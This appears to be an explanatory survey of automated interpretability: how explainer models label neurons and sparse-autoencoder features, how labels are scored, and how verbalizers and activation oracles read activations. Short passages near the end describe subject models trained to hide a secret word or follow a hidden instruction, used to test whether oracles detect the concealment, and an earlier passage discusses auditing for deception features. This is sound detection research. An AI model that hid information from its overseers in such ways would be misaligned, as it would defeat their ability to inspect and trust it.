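# Automated natural-language explanations of neurons and features: how they are made, tested and reported

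## What an automated explanation of a neuron or feature claims

In automated interpretability, one language model writes a short description of what a part of another neural network responds to. Typical descriptions are "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s", and a pipeline can write them for hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than people could inspect by hand. The network under study is called the subject model, the model that writes the description is the explainer, and the description is an explanation, or label. Usually another model, the scorer, uses the explanation to predict where the part will be active. Researchers then compare these predictions with the true activity to judge how good the explanation is.

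### Neurons, attention heads and features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part moves information between tokens. It has several attention heads working in parallel, each with its own pattern of which tokens draw on which. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, mention heads that attend to the adjacent token, heads that follow syntactic dependencies and heads that focus on rare words. The feed-forward part works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's numbers by a matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A neuron is one of the numbers between the two matrices.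 Its value on a token is its activation, and the neuron fires when that value is positive.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one concept, and no short phrase describes such a neuron well. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also mentions a previously reported neuron in an image classifier that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

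The leading hypothesis about the cause is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept has its own direction, a weighted combination of many neurons, and if few concepts are present at any one time. Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic also found that polysemantic neurons can reduce a model's loss without superposition. Their toy model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must split its probability among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that responds to two unrelated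 contexts.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to undo the mixing afterwards. It is a small two-layer network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. Its encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative. Its decoder rebuilds x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a direction the SAE has learned, called a feature, and each f is the activation of that feature on the token. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the feature activations. The penalty drives most activations to zero on any given token.

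Bricken and colleagues focused on an SAE that rewrote the 512 neurons of a one-layer model as 4,096 features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so a perfect explanation of every feature could still leave up to 35% of the variance undescribed. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

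### From fixed concept lists to free text

Naming units began with images. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017, compared the image regions that activate a unit of a vision model with a fixed list of visual concepts and named the unit after a concept that matched well. Feldhus and Kopf point out that the network may have learned something that is not on such a list. MILAN, by Hernandez and colleagues (2022), produced free text instead of choosing from a list. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, describe MILAN as maximising the pointwise mutual information between the description and the image regions on which the unit is active. A phrase scores well on this measure if it fits those regions much better than it fits images in general.

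Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) brought the idea to language models on a large scale in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, based on texts that strongly activated the neuron. Most of the explanations scored poorly. OpenAI listed polysemantic neurons among the method's limitations in its post on the work.

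SAE features seemed to solve the problem, and researchers soon ran the same kind of pipeline on them. Cost had been an obstacle, but in 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could explain 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. SAEs have since drawn criticism, and Feldhus and Kopf cite results from 2025 in which SAEs did worse than linear probes, simple classifiers that researchers fit directly to a model's activations. SAEs are still widely used, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes their features as "highly monosemantic", meaning that each responds to one thing.

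### Four claims in one explanation

Take the explanation "text in Arabic script". Bricken and colleagues examined a feature that fits it in their one-layer model. A reader who meets this label in a figure may take any of four claims from it:

- *Input*: the feature fires when the text is in Arabic script.
- *Exclusivity*: it fires on Arabic script and on little else.
- *Output*: raising its activation makes the model more likely to produce Arabic script.
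- *Role*: the model uses the feature for a particular job, here the prediction of Arabic text.

The input and exclusivity claims need different data to test. The input test takes Arabic text and counts how often the feature is on, while the exclusivity test takes the tokens on which the feature is on and counts how many are Arabic. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate this feature. That share ranges from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5. The input claim holds with some exceptions. In a random sample of texts, the feature did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature fired on those five instead.

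The output tokens that the feature promotes most are Arabic characters and fragments of them. When Bricken and colleagues set the feature to zero, the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, which also supports the role claim. Researchers examine few features this thoroughly. The team chose this one partly because a program can recognise Arabic from character codes, and they note that there is no comparably simple check for a concept such as text about fantasy games.

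*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) combines the input and exclusivity claims in one formal condition. It treats an explanation E as a set of strings. E is correct for a neuron a on a test set Q when, for every string q in Q, the activation a(q) is above zero if and only if q belongs to E. The "if" is the input claim and the "only if" is the exclusivity claim. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also treats concepts as sets, and shows that a search from a concept to its neuron can disagree with a search from the neuron to its concept.

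The words of an explanation often don't pick out a definite set, although all of this assumes that they do. Huang and colleagues quote an explanation from the GPT-2 XL collection, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and ask whether it covers the question mark. More than 30% of the explanations in that collection contain the phrase "related to". Another explanation, "mentions of pizza and related food items", could include all Italian food or only pizza toppings. Vague explanations are hard to refute because a sympathetic reader can interpret them to fit almost any counterexample.

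The input claim can be true when other claims about the neuron are false. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on every full stop and weakly on every comma and digit. An explainer that reads only the strongest examples will write "full stops". The input claim is then true, but the exclusivity claim is false because the neuron also fires on commas and digits. If the weights leading out of the neuron are close to zero, doubling its activation leaves the model's output almost unchanged. The neuron therefore does not push the model towards a capital letter, and the model cannot be relying on it to count sentences. OpenAI's post used these two possible functions to illustrate what its explanations leave open about a neuron that activates on periods. If a neuron that prompts capitals, one that counts sentences and one that does nothing all fire on the same tokens, a test of where they fire gives all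 three the same score.

A real feature's label may fit its strongest activations but not its weaker ones. The best-known feature of Templeton and colleagues is labelled "Golden Gate Bridge". Its strongest activations are almost all references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports grades that Claude 3 Opus gave to activating texts, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that by this rubric the bridge is irrelevant to the median text where the feature is active. *Scaling Monosemanticity* defends the label by arguing that the largest activations have the most effect on behaviour. That is a fair reason to trust the label when the feature is strongly active, but if someone treated any activation as a sign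 of the bridge, most detections would be false.

A feature's effect on the output can differ altogether from the inputs that activate it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and finance but promotes the concept of war when amplified. The two are related, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", but the effect would be hard to guess from a label that describes only the activating texts. Some methods therefore start from the output. The method in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) amplifies a feature inside a vision encoder while the input is a blank white image, and uses the attached language model's description of the image as the explanation. Such a label describes the feature's effect on the output, so whether it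 also describes the inputs that activate the feature still needs to be tested.

The output and role claims are the hardest pair to separate. The output claim is about what happens when an experimenter changes an activation, while the role claim is about what the model does with the activations that arise in ordinary use. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a feature that fires on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid function inputs, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. The paper notes that these observations show that the feature responds to bugs, but not whether it has any effect. It then reports experiments that changed the feature's activation. On correct code, setting the feature to three times its maximum made the model produce an error message. On faulty code, setting it to minus five times the maximum made the model give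 the output that correct code would have given. These results strongly support the output claim. They are weaker evidence about the feature's everyday role, because both settings are outside its natural range, which is never negative. Two components can also share a label but differ in role. Huang and colleagues suggest that of two neurons with the explanation "numerical values", one may detect a number and the other compare two numbers.

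### What researchers use explanations for

Automated explanations are most often used to give a component a readable name in a figure or list. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), a paper on tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, uses GPT-5 to name each of 32 SAE features from the 15 responses that activate it most. This procedure can directly support a statement about those 15 responses, but readers will tend to infer that the feature also responds exclusively to what the name describes.

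Researchers also use explanations to compare models and methods. In these cases the paper reports the explanations' scores, and their wording hardly matters. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests a model design that keeps only a few neurons active at a time. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons, then used each description to predict which of 20 unseen texts would activate the neuron. Its average accuracy was 0.866, which the paper presents as evidence that the neurons are more interpretable than those of an ordinary dense model. Templeton and colleagues use automated explanations to compare SAE features with neurons, and researchers also rank SAEs this way. Such comparisons are based on input and exclusivity, and don't measure what the components do.

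Steering means raising or lowering a feature to change what the model writes, so it relies on an explanation's claim about the feature's effect on output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call steering a common use of explanations, yet most explanations are based on inputs. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature an input score, for how well the texts that activate it match the tokens its direction promotes, and an output score, for how well those tokens match its effect on generated text. Features with high output scores steered the model well, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept. Someone who chooses a feature by its label may therefore pick one that steers poorly and be unable to tell this from the label.

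Other researchers label the nodes of circuits, which are subnetworks of components that together carry out a task. A labelled circuit describes how the model computes something, so each label is a claim about its node's role in that computation. Feldhus and Kopf report that people still wrote the descriptions in the best-known circuit studies, and they consider fully automatic description of whole circuits an open problem.

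Audits place the heaviest demands on explanations. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an automated agent that runs its own experiments on vision models and has been used to search for biased outputs in an image classifier. In language models, auditors hope to find signs of deception or dangerous knowledge inside the network before they show in its behaviour. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying, power-seeking and bioweapons, but warned against reading much into this, since a model may know about lies, or be capable of lying, without lying to anyone. A feature that fires on stories about liars would reasonably be labelled "deception", but an auditor who took that label as evidence of a deceptive model would be inferring a role claim from an input claim without an experiment to support it.

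## How pipelines write explanations from activation examples

The pipeline runs a large corpus through the subject model, selects passages on which the feature is active, and asks an explainer what those passages have in common. The answer becomes the feature's label. A label such as "deception" may rest on as few as five short excerpts. Each step involves choices, some of which determine whether the label fits all of the feature's activations or only the strongest ones.

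### From corpus to explanation

OpenAI built its 2023 pipeline to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL. EleutherAI's open-source library Delphi does the same for SAE features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Delphi works and measures the effects of changing its settings.

Both pipelines begin by recording activations. OpenAI took 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training data, about 3.8 million tokens, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023). Delphi uses 10 million tokens from a public training corpus, in pieces of 256 tokens. The pipeline runs each piece through the subject model, and through the SAE if there is one, and stores the activations with their positions in the text. Only a few dozen SAE features are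 active on a typical token, so the pipeline can store just the nonzero activations.

The corpus determines which features get an explanation. Paulo and colleagues used an SAE with 131,000 features for each layer of Gemma 2 9B. On average, 15% of a layer's features never fired in Delphi's 10 million tokens, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. This was partly because the text was split into short pieces. With pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, only 5% never fired. On the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, the share fell to 1% even with short pieces. A feature that never fires in one corpus may therefore fire on different text. The features that did fire got about equally good explanations from either corpus.

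Next, the pipeline selects a small set of excerpts for each component. OpenAI took the five with the highest single activations. Delphi takes 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, drawn from both strong and weak activations.

The example below illustrates the next step with an invented feature that fires on four excerpts. The pipeline has rescaled the feature's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, as OpenAI's pipeline did.

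| Excerpt | Active words | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| the pipe under the sink was leaking again | leaking | 10 |
| oil had leaked onto the garage floor | leaked | 9 |
| a staff member leaked the memo to a reporter | leaked | 4 |
| news of the merger got out on Friday | got out | 2 |

OpenAI's format would list the first excerpt one token per line with each token's activation beside it, such as 0 for "pipe" and 10 for "leaking". Delphi would print the sentence normally, put marks around "leaking" and give its activation at the end. The prompt then asks for a short description of what the excerpts have in common. Given all four, the explainer might write "something getting out of where it should stay, such as a liquid or a secret". The pipeline extracts this phrase from the answer and stores it as the feature's explanation. People who later see the phrase in a figure often won't have the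 four excerpts to check it against.

Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing explanations costs $200 per million features, which looks low. The 40 excerpts alone total 1,280 tokens per feature, which would cost over $400 per million features at the price per token implied by their scoring estimates. A laboratory could afford to label every feature of a large SAE at either price.

### Which examples go into the prompt

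If the pipeline had used only the two strongest excerpts, the explainer would probably have written "liquids leaking from pipes or tanks", because the prompt would have contained nothing about secrets. That explanation fits both excerpts but doesn't fit the memo or the merger.

Paulo and colleagues found a real feature like this in Gemma 2 9B. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, was first given the feature's strongest examples and described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. When given examples drawn at random, it described words for separation, such as buffers, zones and cushions, and added "buff", "buffs" and the name "Buffy". The weaker activations seem to depend on spelling as much as meaning, which the first description leaves out.

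Paulo and colleagues compared such explanations mainly with two tests, in which a scorer model uses the explanation to classify excerpts. In detection, the scorer predicts whether a whole excerpt activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the scorer classifies them as fitting the explanation or not. Guessing scores about 0.5 on either test. The narrow description of the buffer feature scored 0.74 on detection and 0.80 on fuzzing, while the broad one scored 0.93 and 0.95.

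Random examples can also make an explanation worse. Another feature in the same SAE fires most strongly on descriptions of food, often leftovers. The explainer recognised this from the top examples, and its description scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. From random examples, it wrote a long phrase about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, hardly better than guessing. Weak activations help when they belong to a pattern the explainer can recognise, but they obscure the pattern when they look like scattered function words.

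Broader sampling scored slightly higher across several hundred features. The table lists median scores from Paulo and colleagues for this choice and several others.

| Choice | Option | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of examples | strongest activations | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| | random activations | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | equal numbers from each activation level | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Number of examples | 10 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
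| | 20 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| | 40 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | 60 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Prompt | with activation values | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | without activation values | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| | with step-by-step reasoning | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Explainer | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| | a person | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Control | a random explanation | 0.51 | 0.51 |

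Scores vary much more between features than between settings, so a poor score usually has more to do with the feature. With 40 examples, the middle half of the features scored between 0.67 and 0.86 on fuzzing, while no setting in the table moves the median by more than 0.06.

Explanations written from top examples were better at rejecting texts that don't activate the feature, but they missed more of the texts that activate it weakly. The averages don't show this trade-off. A pipeline that uses top examples for both writing and scoring explanations will not detect these misses, and Paulo and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for working this way.

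Not all their results favour broad sampling. Another test uses a small model to embed the explanation and the excerpts, turning each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and checks whether the explanation is closer to the excerpts that activate the feature than to those that don't. Top examples did best on this test, scoring 0.70 against 0.66 for random ones. Fuzzing and detection probably deserve more weight, though, because they are closer to how people use a label, which is to read it and expect certain texts to activate the feature.

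Texts that don't activate the component are also useful evidence. In the invented case, the explainer could infer from an activation of 0 on "the plumber fitted a new pipe under the sink" that plumbing alone does not activate the component. Delphi's prompt contains only activating examples. In a later stage of OpenAI's pipeline, GPT-4 suggested texts that might contradict its explanation, the pipeline measured the neuron's activations on them, and GPT-4 used the results to revise the explanation. Revising explanations this way raised their scores.

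Paulo and colleagues found that small changes in excerpt length made little difference. They consider 32 tokens enough for most features, but expect poor explanations for features that depend on longer stretches of text. For example, a feature might fire when a speaker contradicts something said a page earlier. The explainer would receive only the contradicting sentences, which might have nothing visible in common, and would have to base its label on incidental similarities in their wording.

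### The prompt and the explainer

Lee and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's format, with one token and one number per line, was hard for a model to read. The format takes four times as many tokens as the text itself, and the average prompt, at 2,338 tokens, filled more than half of the 4,096-token limit of most of their models. They tried four other formats with the same worked examples. The best, called Summary, prints the plain excerpt and then lists its most active tokens, and needs only 959 tokens.

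With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the Summary format raised the average simulation score of randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. The simulation score is the correlation between the true activations and those that a model predicts from the explanation. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the two formats scored about the same, at 0.124 for Summary and 0.121 for the original. Summary is worth using with either explainer because it is cheaper, but it improved only GPT-3.5's explanations. Lee and colleagues also found that adding activation values to a readable format did not help GPT-3.5, and in Delphi the values raised the score by about 0.01.

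Researchers have tested the wording of the instructions less than the format, although the wording affects what kind of answer is possible. Under Delphi's prompt, the explainer must concisely describe what the examples share, must not list possible interpretations, and may leave out uninformative examples. These rules suit a feature that responds to one thing. If a feature responds to two, the explainer has to ignore one of them or find a phrase vague enough to cover both, and readers can't tell from the answer which it did.

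One of the worked examples in the same prompt is questionable. It pairs three excerpts, containing the idioms "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", with the model answer "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." Three excerpts are weak evidence for the part about sentiment, and an explainer that imitates this answer may well add qualifications that its own examples do not support.

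Asking the explainer to reason before it writes an explanation has helped little. EleutherAI had it list a few active and surrounding tokens, then note what the excerpts shared, then list the tokens that the feature makes more likely. Paulo and colleagues left step-by-step reasoning out of their main experiments because it took much longer and hardly changed the scores.

Other prompts are designed to produce very short labels. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their explanations, offers one that gives the explainer 24 tokens around each point of maximum activation and the ten tokens that the feature promotes most. The site's listed results include "Time words" and "adjust". Labels this short are especially vague. For example, "adjust" could mean the verb or the idea of changing something to fit.

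More capable explainer models write better explanations, up to a point. OpenAI found that average scores rose with the explainer's capabilities, but that people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4. In a later comparison by Paulo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B clearly beat the 8B version but matched both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people on fuzzing and detection. People still did better on simulation, which requires a prediction for each token. Their explanations scored 0.36, against 0.30 for Claude and 0.29 for Llama 70B. The comparison covers only 100 features, and they had tuned the prompt for Llama, so Claude might have done better with its own prompt. Explainer models have also improved a great deal since then.

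### Selecting and revising explanations

An explainer can give different answers to the same prompt, so a pipeline can ask for several and keep the best. Choi and colleagues did this for neurons in 2024, and *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* applies the idea to images. Every candidate has to be scored, and Paulo and colleagues estimate that fuzzing with Llama 3.1 70B costs about $7 per thousand explanations. Selection also inflates the winner's score, because scores on a small sample of texts are noisy. Even if ten explanations are equally good, the one with the highest score will appear better than the average. The gain is real only if it persists on texts that weren't used to choose the explanation.

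Selecting among candidate explanations can't produce one that the explainer didn't generate. For that, the pipeline needs new evidence, which agents collect by running their own experiments. MAIA, which Atkinson and Feucht discuss, proposes images, reads the neuron's activations on them and uses the results to plan its next experiment. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) introduces InterpAgent, a similar agent for language models.

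InterpAgent starts from an ordinary one-shot explanation. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the explanation is right and 12 similar prompts that should not, runs them all through the subject model, and scores the explanation on seven metrics. It then revises the explanation based on its weakest metrics, for up to four rounds in the experiments. For example, an agent like this might start with "liquids leaking from pipes or tanks", test "the memo leaked on Monday" as a control, and widen the description if the feature fires on it.

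The best evidence for the method is a feature in the model Gemma 2 2B. The one-shot explanation described the feature as expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology, but didn't mention that its strongest examples were in informal French. All four revisions mentioned the French, so one round of testing was enough to correct the omission. The original label would have misled people who used it.

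The overall results are much weaker than they look. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report how often a revised explanation ranked above the original and all the other revisions:

| Explainer | Original ranked first | A revision ranked first | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.6% | 63.5% | 1,600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 79.2% | 300 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.7% | 83.3% | 60 |

The original competes with up to four revisions. With all four, a random ranking would put the original first 20% of the time and a revision first the other 80%. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that 80%, and with GPT-4o mini the original won more often than the revisions from any single round. These win rates don't show that revising works. They don't prove it useless either, because revisions of the same explanation resemble one another and tend to win or lose together, so 80% is not an exact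 benchmark. It would be more informative to compare the original directly with the last revision, on prompts that neither was used to produce.

The individual scores are also unstable. For the French feature, two of the revisions describe informal French phrases in discussions of technology and troubleshooting, in nearly the same words. In the test of one revision, the feature was 2.24 standard deviations more active on the prompts meant to activate it than on the controls, but in the test of the other it was 0.72 standard deviations less active. Because the two explanations mean the same thing, this difference must come largely from the prompts that the agent happened to write.

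Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also used the loop on 14 neurons in a small model of Python code trained to keep most of its weights at zero. The explanations predicted the neurons' responses to test prompts with a mean accuracy of 75%. The agent did best where the syntax was unmistakable, as with import statements, and worse where context mattered. There is no one-shot figure to compare this with, so it doesn't measure how much revision improved the explanations.

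Revising explanations is affordable for a study of a few hundred important features, but the added time and cost are not trivial. With GPT-4o mini, InterpAgent made 13 model calls per feature instead of one and took about three minutes instead of seven seconds. The cost rose from $0.0002 to $0.006 per feature, or $6 per thousand features. At that rate, an SAE with 34 million features would cost about $200,000 to explain.

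### Several descriptions for one component

InterpAgent flags a feature as polysemantic when two different explanations do about equally well. In one example, the two best candidates were "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research", so a single label would have left one of them out.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) normally produces several descriptions for each neuron. A model first writes one long explanation of the neuron's strongest examples, keeping every plausible cue. The pipeline splits this explanation into single conditions, then uses an embedding model and a clustering algorithm to group conditions with similar meanings. Each group yields one description, which the pipeline revises for about five rounds, with the scores of all earlier versions in the prompt. For the invented feature, it might return "liquids leaking from pipes or tanks"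 and "secrets becoming public".

Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B received between 4.5 and 5.5 descriptions on average, depending on the layer, and those in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B between 2.2 and 2.5. The method gets these numbers by grouping the explainer's phrases, so they don't directly measure how many concepts a neuron responds to. An explainer that varies its wording more will produce more groups from the same activations, and a concept missing from the first explanation cannot be added later. The first explanation also uses only strong activations, so the method misses the memo and the merger unless they are among the top examples.

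Revising the descriptions raised the correlation between predicted and true activations by roughly 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer that Liu and colleagues tested. In layer 5 of Llama, for example, it rose from 0.453 to 0.508. The baseline is the same pipeline without the revising step, so the gain comes from the feedback. Because the baseline already has several descriptions per neuron, these figures don't show how much several descriptions improve on one, which is the more interesting question for a polysemantic neuron. Each description also has to predict only its own share of the neuron's strong activations, which is easier than predicting all of them, so its score in NeuronScope is not comparable with the score of a single explanation that has to cover them all.

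### Descriptions from what a feature promotes

All the methods so far describe the inputs that activate a feature, and better examples would not show how it affects the model's output. Output-centred methods give the explainer a list of tokens that the feature makes more likely, either instead of the activating texts or alongside them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues find these tokens in two ways. One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last layer into a score for each token, and takes the tokens with the highest scores. The other amplifies the feature while the model reads ordinary text, and records which tokens gain most in probability.

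For the invented feature, the list might begin with "from", "onto" and "into". The feature would then mainly help the model continue a sentence after "leaked", and amplifying it would produce prepositions rather than stories about leaks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that output-centred descriptions captured a feature's effect on the output better than input-based ones, and that combining the two did best on both input and output tests.

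Paulo and colleagues use a version of the second method. Their pipeline takes ten prompts and cuts each one off at the first token on which the feature fires. It then amplifies the feature there and shows the explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, the tokens whose probability rose most. They argue that to describe a late feature by its inputs, the explainer has to put into words what all the earlier layers computed, which may be very complicated, while the feature's effect on the next token can still be simple. For example, one feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words related to reputation, but no simple description fits the texts that activate it, and its input-based explanation scored only 0.6 on detection. Someone who filtered features by that score would discard this one as uninterpretable.

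### Steering in place of top images

Top examples can also be too narrow in vision models. If a feature responds to dense branches, the photographs with the most branches may all include a bird, and the explainer then describes the bird. This happened with a feature in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, where the explanation from top images was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms." Steering the encoder on a blank image gave "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries."

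Steering uses no photographs, so unrelated content in them can't affect the explanation, but its explanations are worse on average. To test an explanation, the researchers had an image generator draw what it describes, then measured how often such an image activated the feature more than a random photograph did, with 0.5 being chance. For a middle layer of Gemma 3's image encoder, steering scored 0.675. Explanations based on the five top images, each with a heat map showing where the feature was active, scored 0.791. A hybrid that shows the top images while amplifying the feature scored 0.838. The methods ranked similarly on the encoder of another model, InternVL3-14B. A second test measured how far the image region that fits the explanation overlaps with the region where the feature is active. The methods hardly differed, scoring 0.211 for steering, 0.198 for top images and 0.203 for the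 hybrid.

The researchers also counted how often top images led to the same kind of error as in the bird example. They took the 300 features on which steering and top images differed most in overlap. For 125 of these features in Gemma 3, the explanation from heat maps named an animal where steering had named a background. The share among all features is probably far lower, because these were the most extreme cases. The hybrid reduced the count only to 116. Blacking out the inactive parts of each image, which hid the bird from the explainer, reduced it to 23 without any steering. This also lowered the score on generated images from 0.791 to 0.723, perhaps because the explainer sometimes needs the surroundings to identify the part that is left visible.

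## Models trained to read an explanation out of activations

The pipelines described so far study a component through the texts that activate it or the tokens it promotes. A second family of methods feeds the subject model's internal numbers into a language model, called a verbalizer, which describes them without a list of examples. The input is usually an activation vector, the full list of numbers that the subject model computes for one token at one layer. The verbalizer is normally a copy of the subject model, because a copy already works with vectors of this kind.

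Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, use a copy of the subject model without training it. The researcher runs the subject model on a text, takes the vector at the last token and inserts it into a second prompt, such as "The name of the city is" (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, 2025). The copy then continues this prompt as if it had computed the vector itself. Researchers usually score Patchscopes generously, by inserting the vector at every layer in turn and counting a success if any answer is right, but someone who doesn't already know the city can't tell which layer's answer to believe.

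### Training on questions with known answers

Training makes verbalizers more dependable. In 2024, Pan and colleagues built LatentQA, a dataset in which the answer to each question is known from the text that produced the vectors. For example, a model is instructed to talk like a pirate, and the verbalizer learns to describe the assistant's tone from the vectors of the conversation that follows. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended this to a verbalizer meant to answer any question about any vector.

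The prompt to an activation oracle gives the layer number, one placeholder token for each vector, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the method adds each vector v to the oracle's own activation vector h at the placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The double bars stand for length, so the added vector is always as long as h. This puts vectors from different sources on a common scale, but it removes their original lengths from the oracle's input.

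The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. The first kind is the LatentQA questions, and the second is yes/no questions adapted from seven classification datasets. In the third, the oracle receives 1 to 20 consecutive vectors and has to predict the tokens that came before or after them. This task needs no labels and works with any text. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 GPU-hours for a 70-billion-parameter model.

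Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on subject models that concealed information. In one test, 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle received vectors from prompts that didn't contain the word and named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B followed a hidden instruction, which the oracle identified in 59% of cases, compared with 52%. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, prompting the subject model to complete a sentence such as "The secret is" worked better than the oracle.

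Oracles often guess wrong, and nothing in their training teaches them to express doubt. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this to LatentQA, because many of its questions concern details of a complicated prompt that the vectors may not contain, so the oracle learns to guess. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that the text of the first part would not answer but its activation vectors might. This change raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and all their changes together raised it to 0.435.

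The improved oracles still often produce made-up details, but sampling several answers helps catch them. On the secret-word task, 46.6% of answers from a single token's vector were right. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases passed the filter.

### Training on reconstruction

An oracle learns to answer questions from examples whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without such examples. Their method, developed at Anthropic, resembles an SAE with a piece of text in the middle instead of a list of feature activations. A verbalizer V reads an activation vector h and writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens. A second model, the reconstructor R, reads only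 z and produces a vector of the same size as h. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two vectors:

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is a text sampled from V(h)

The reconstructor is a copy of the subject model cut off at the layer h came from, with a learned affine map applied to its output at the last token. It learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a text more likely when the reconstructor reconstructs h more accurately from it. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from readable language.

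The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the average vector. Always returning the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8, so their reconstructions from text missed 20% to 40% of the variance.

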